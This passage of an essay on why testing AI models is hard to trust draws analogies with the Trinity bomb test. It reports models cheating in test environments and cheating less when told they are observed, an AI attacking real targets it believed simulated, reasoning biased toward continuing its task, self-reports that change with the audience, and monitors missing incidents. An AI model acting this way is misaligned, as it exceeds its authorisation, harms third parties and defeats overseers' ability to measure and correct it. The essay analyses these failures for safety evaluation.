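A well-behaved model could notice that a test looks artificial and still act as it would anywhere else, so this awareness matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in a test environment that offered an easy chance to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The earlier Fable 5.1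 cheated in 57 and 53 per cent. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it tentative. But if the result holds up, a developer whose test was obvious would have measured a cheating rate of 7 per cent in a model that otherwise cheated about five times as often.

In the break-ins during cybersecurity exercises, the models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as part of a test. In July Anthropic called the break-ins closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that Claude's own statements did not justify such confidence about what Claude had believed.

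Its investigators had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real hardly changed what the model did, although it acknowledged more often that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they were shown individual pieces of the evidence without the history. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

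The investigators also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A model's account of itself can therefore depend on who it is told will read it, so an argument for alignment can't rely much on such accounts. Even separate sources of evidence can share the same error. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the worst incident because, like the model, it wrongly treated everything as simulated. However, Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

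Examining the model's internal activity might eventually avoid the problem, much as measuring a cross section is better than asking someone to estimate it. In the September assessment, evidence from this method only "weakly" suggested that what Mythos 5 said sometimes differed from its internal state.

### Testing in small steps

AI developers do have one great advantage over the wartime physicists. A developer can run a model thousands of times in a closed environment, watch what it does, and retrain or withdraw it if the results are bad. It can also start with a small model, then release a larger one to its own staff, and then to a few customers. If Trinity had failed, the physicists could not have rerun it from five minutes before the explosion with one detail changed, but Anthropic did something very like that with Mythos 5.

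OpenAI has made such stages part of its procedure. According to the company, GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, and it was released first to a limited set of organisations. After an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI had also built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The Trinity physicists could not have made nitrogen safer in this way, but they did not need to.

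Enough tests could in principle show that failure is very unlikely. If a model completes n independent trials without failing, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Reaching Compton's threshold of three in a million would take around a million trials without a failure, which a large company could run. But the result applies to real use only if the trials resemble the situations the model will face and the model does not behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

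Soon after the launch, on 9 September, OpenAI acknowledged this limit by updating its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A score of zero on a test designed around one incident is good evidence that the company has dealt with incidents like that one, but much weaker evidence about the next incident, which may look quite different.

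Results at one level of ability may also fail to carry over to the next. A weak model may behave well only because it can't do anything else, and a stronger one may have abilities that make the old test unreliable. In one small example, peralice published a finding that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that someone is testing them, and four days later Fable 5.2 came out and behaved differently.

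Faster progress makes this worse. If models improve twice as fast, testers must either examine each level of ability in half the time or accept jumps in ability twice as large between tests.

No small trial fully reproduces the situation in which an argument for trusting a model matters most, when the model could cause a catastrophe and nothing else would stop it. The first such situation will be as new as Trinity was. Developers can reduce the danger by giving a model more freedom gradually, so that if it misuses that freedom, it does so while the damage is still limited. This works only if a model with bad aims would take a small opportunity rather than wait for a bigger one.

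Nuclear weapons designers faced a milder version of the same problem as their bombs grew, but they could tell from LA-602's arithmetic how quickly the margin was shrinking and which part of the argument they could no longer use. AI developers have no formula for deciding which earlier test results still apply.

Developers could partly make up for this by predicting, before they train a model, how often it will fail in tests and in real use, and then publishing how the predictions turned out. Physicists trusted Gamow's formula beyond the range of their measurements because it had succeeded wherever they could check it, and accurate predictions over several generations of models would justify some of the same trust. Developers are not close to having such a record. Anthropic's audits before release did not lead the company to expect misalignment as severe as it found in September, and it describes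 building tests that represent how a model will behave in use as an open research problem.
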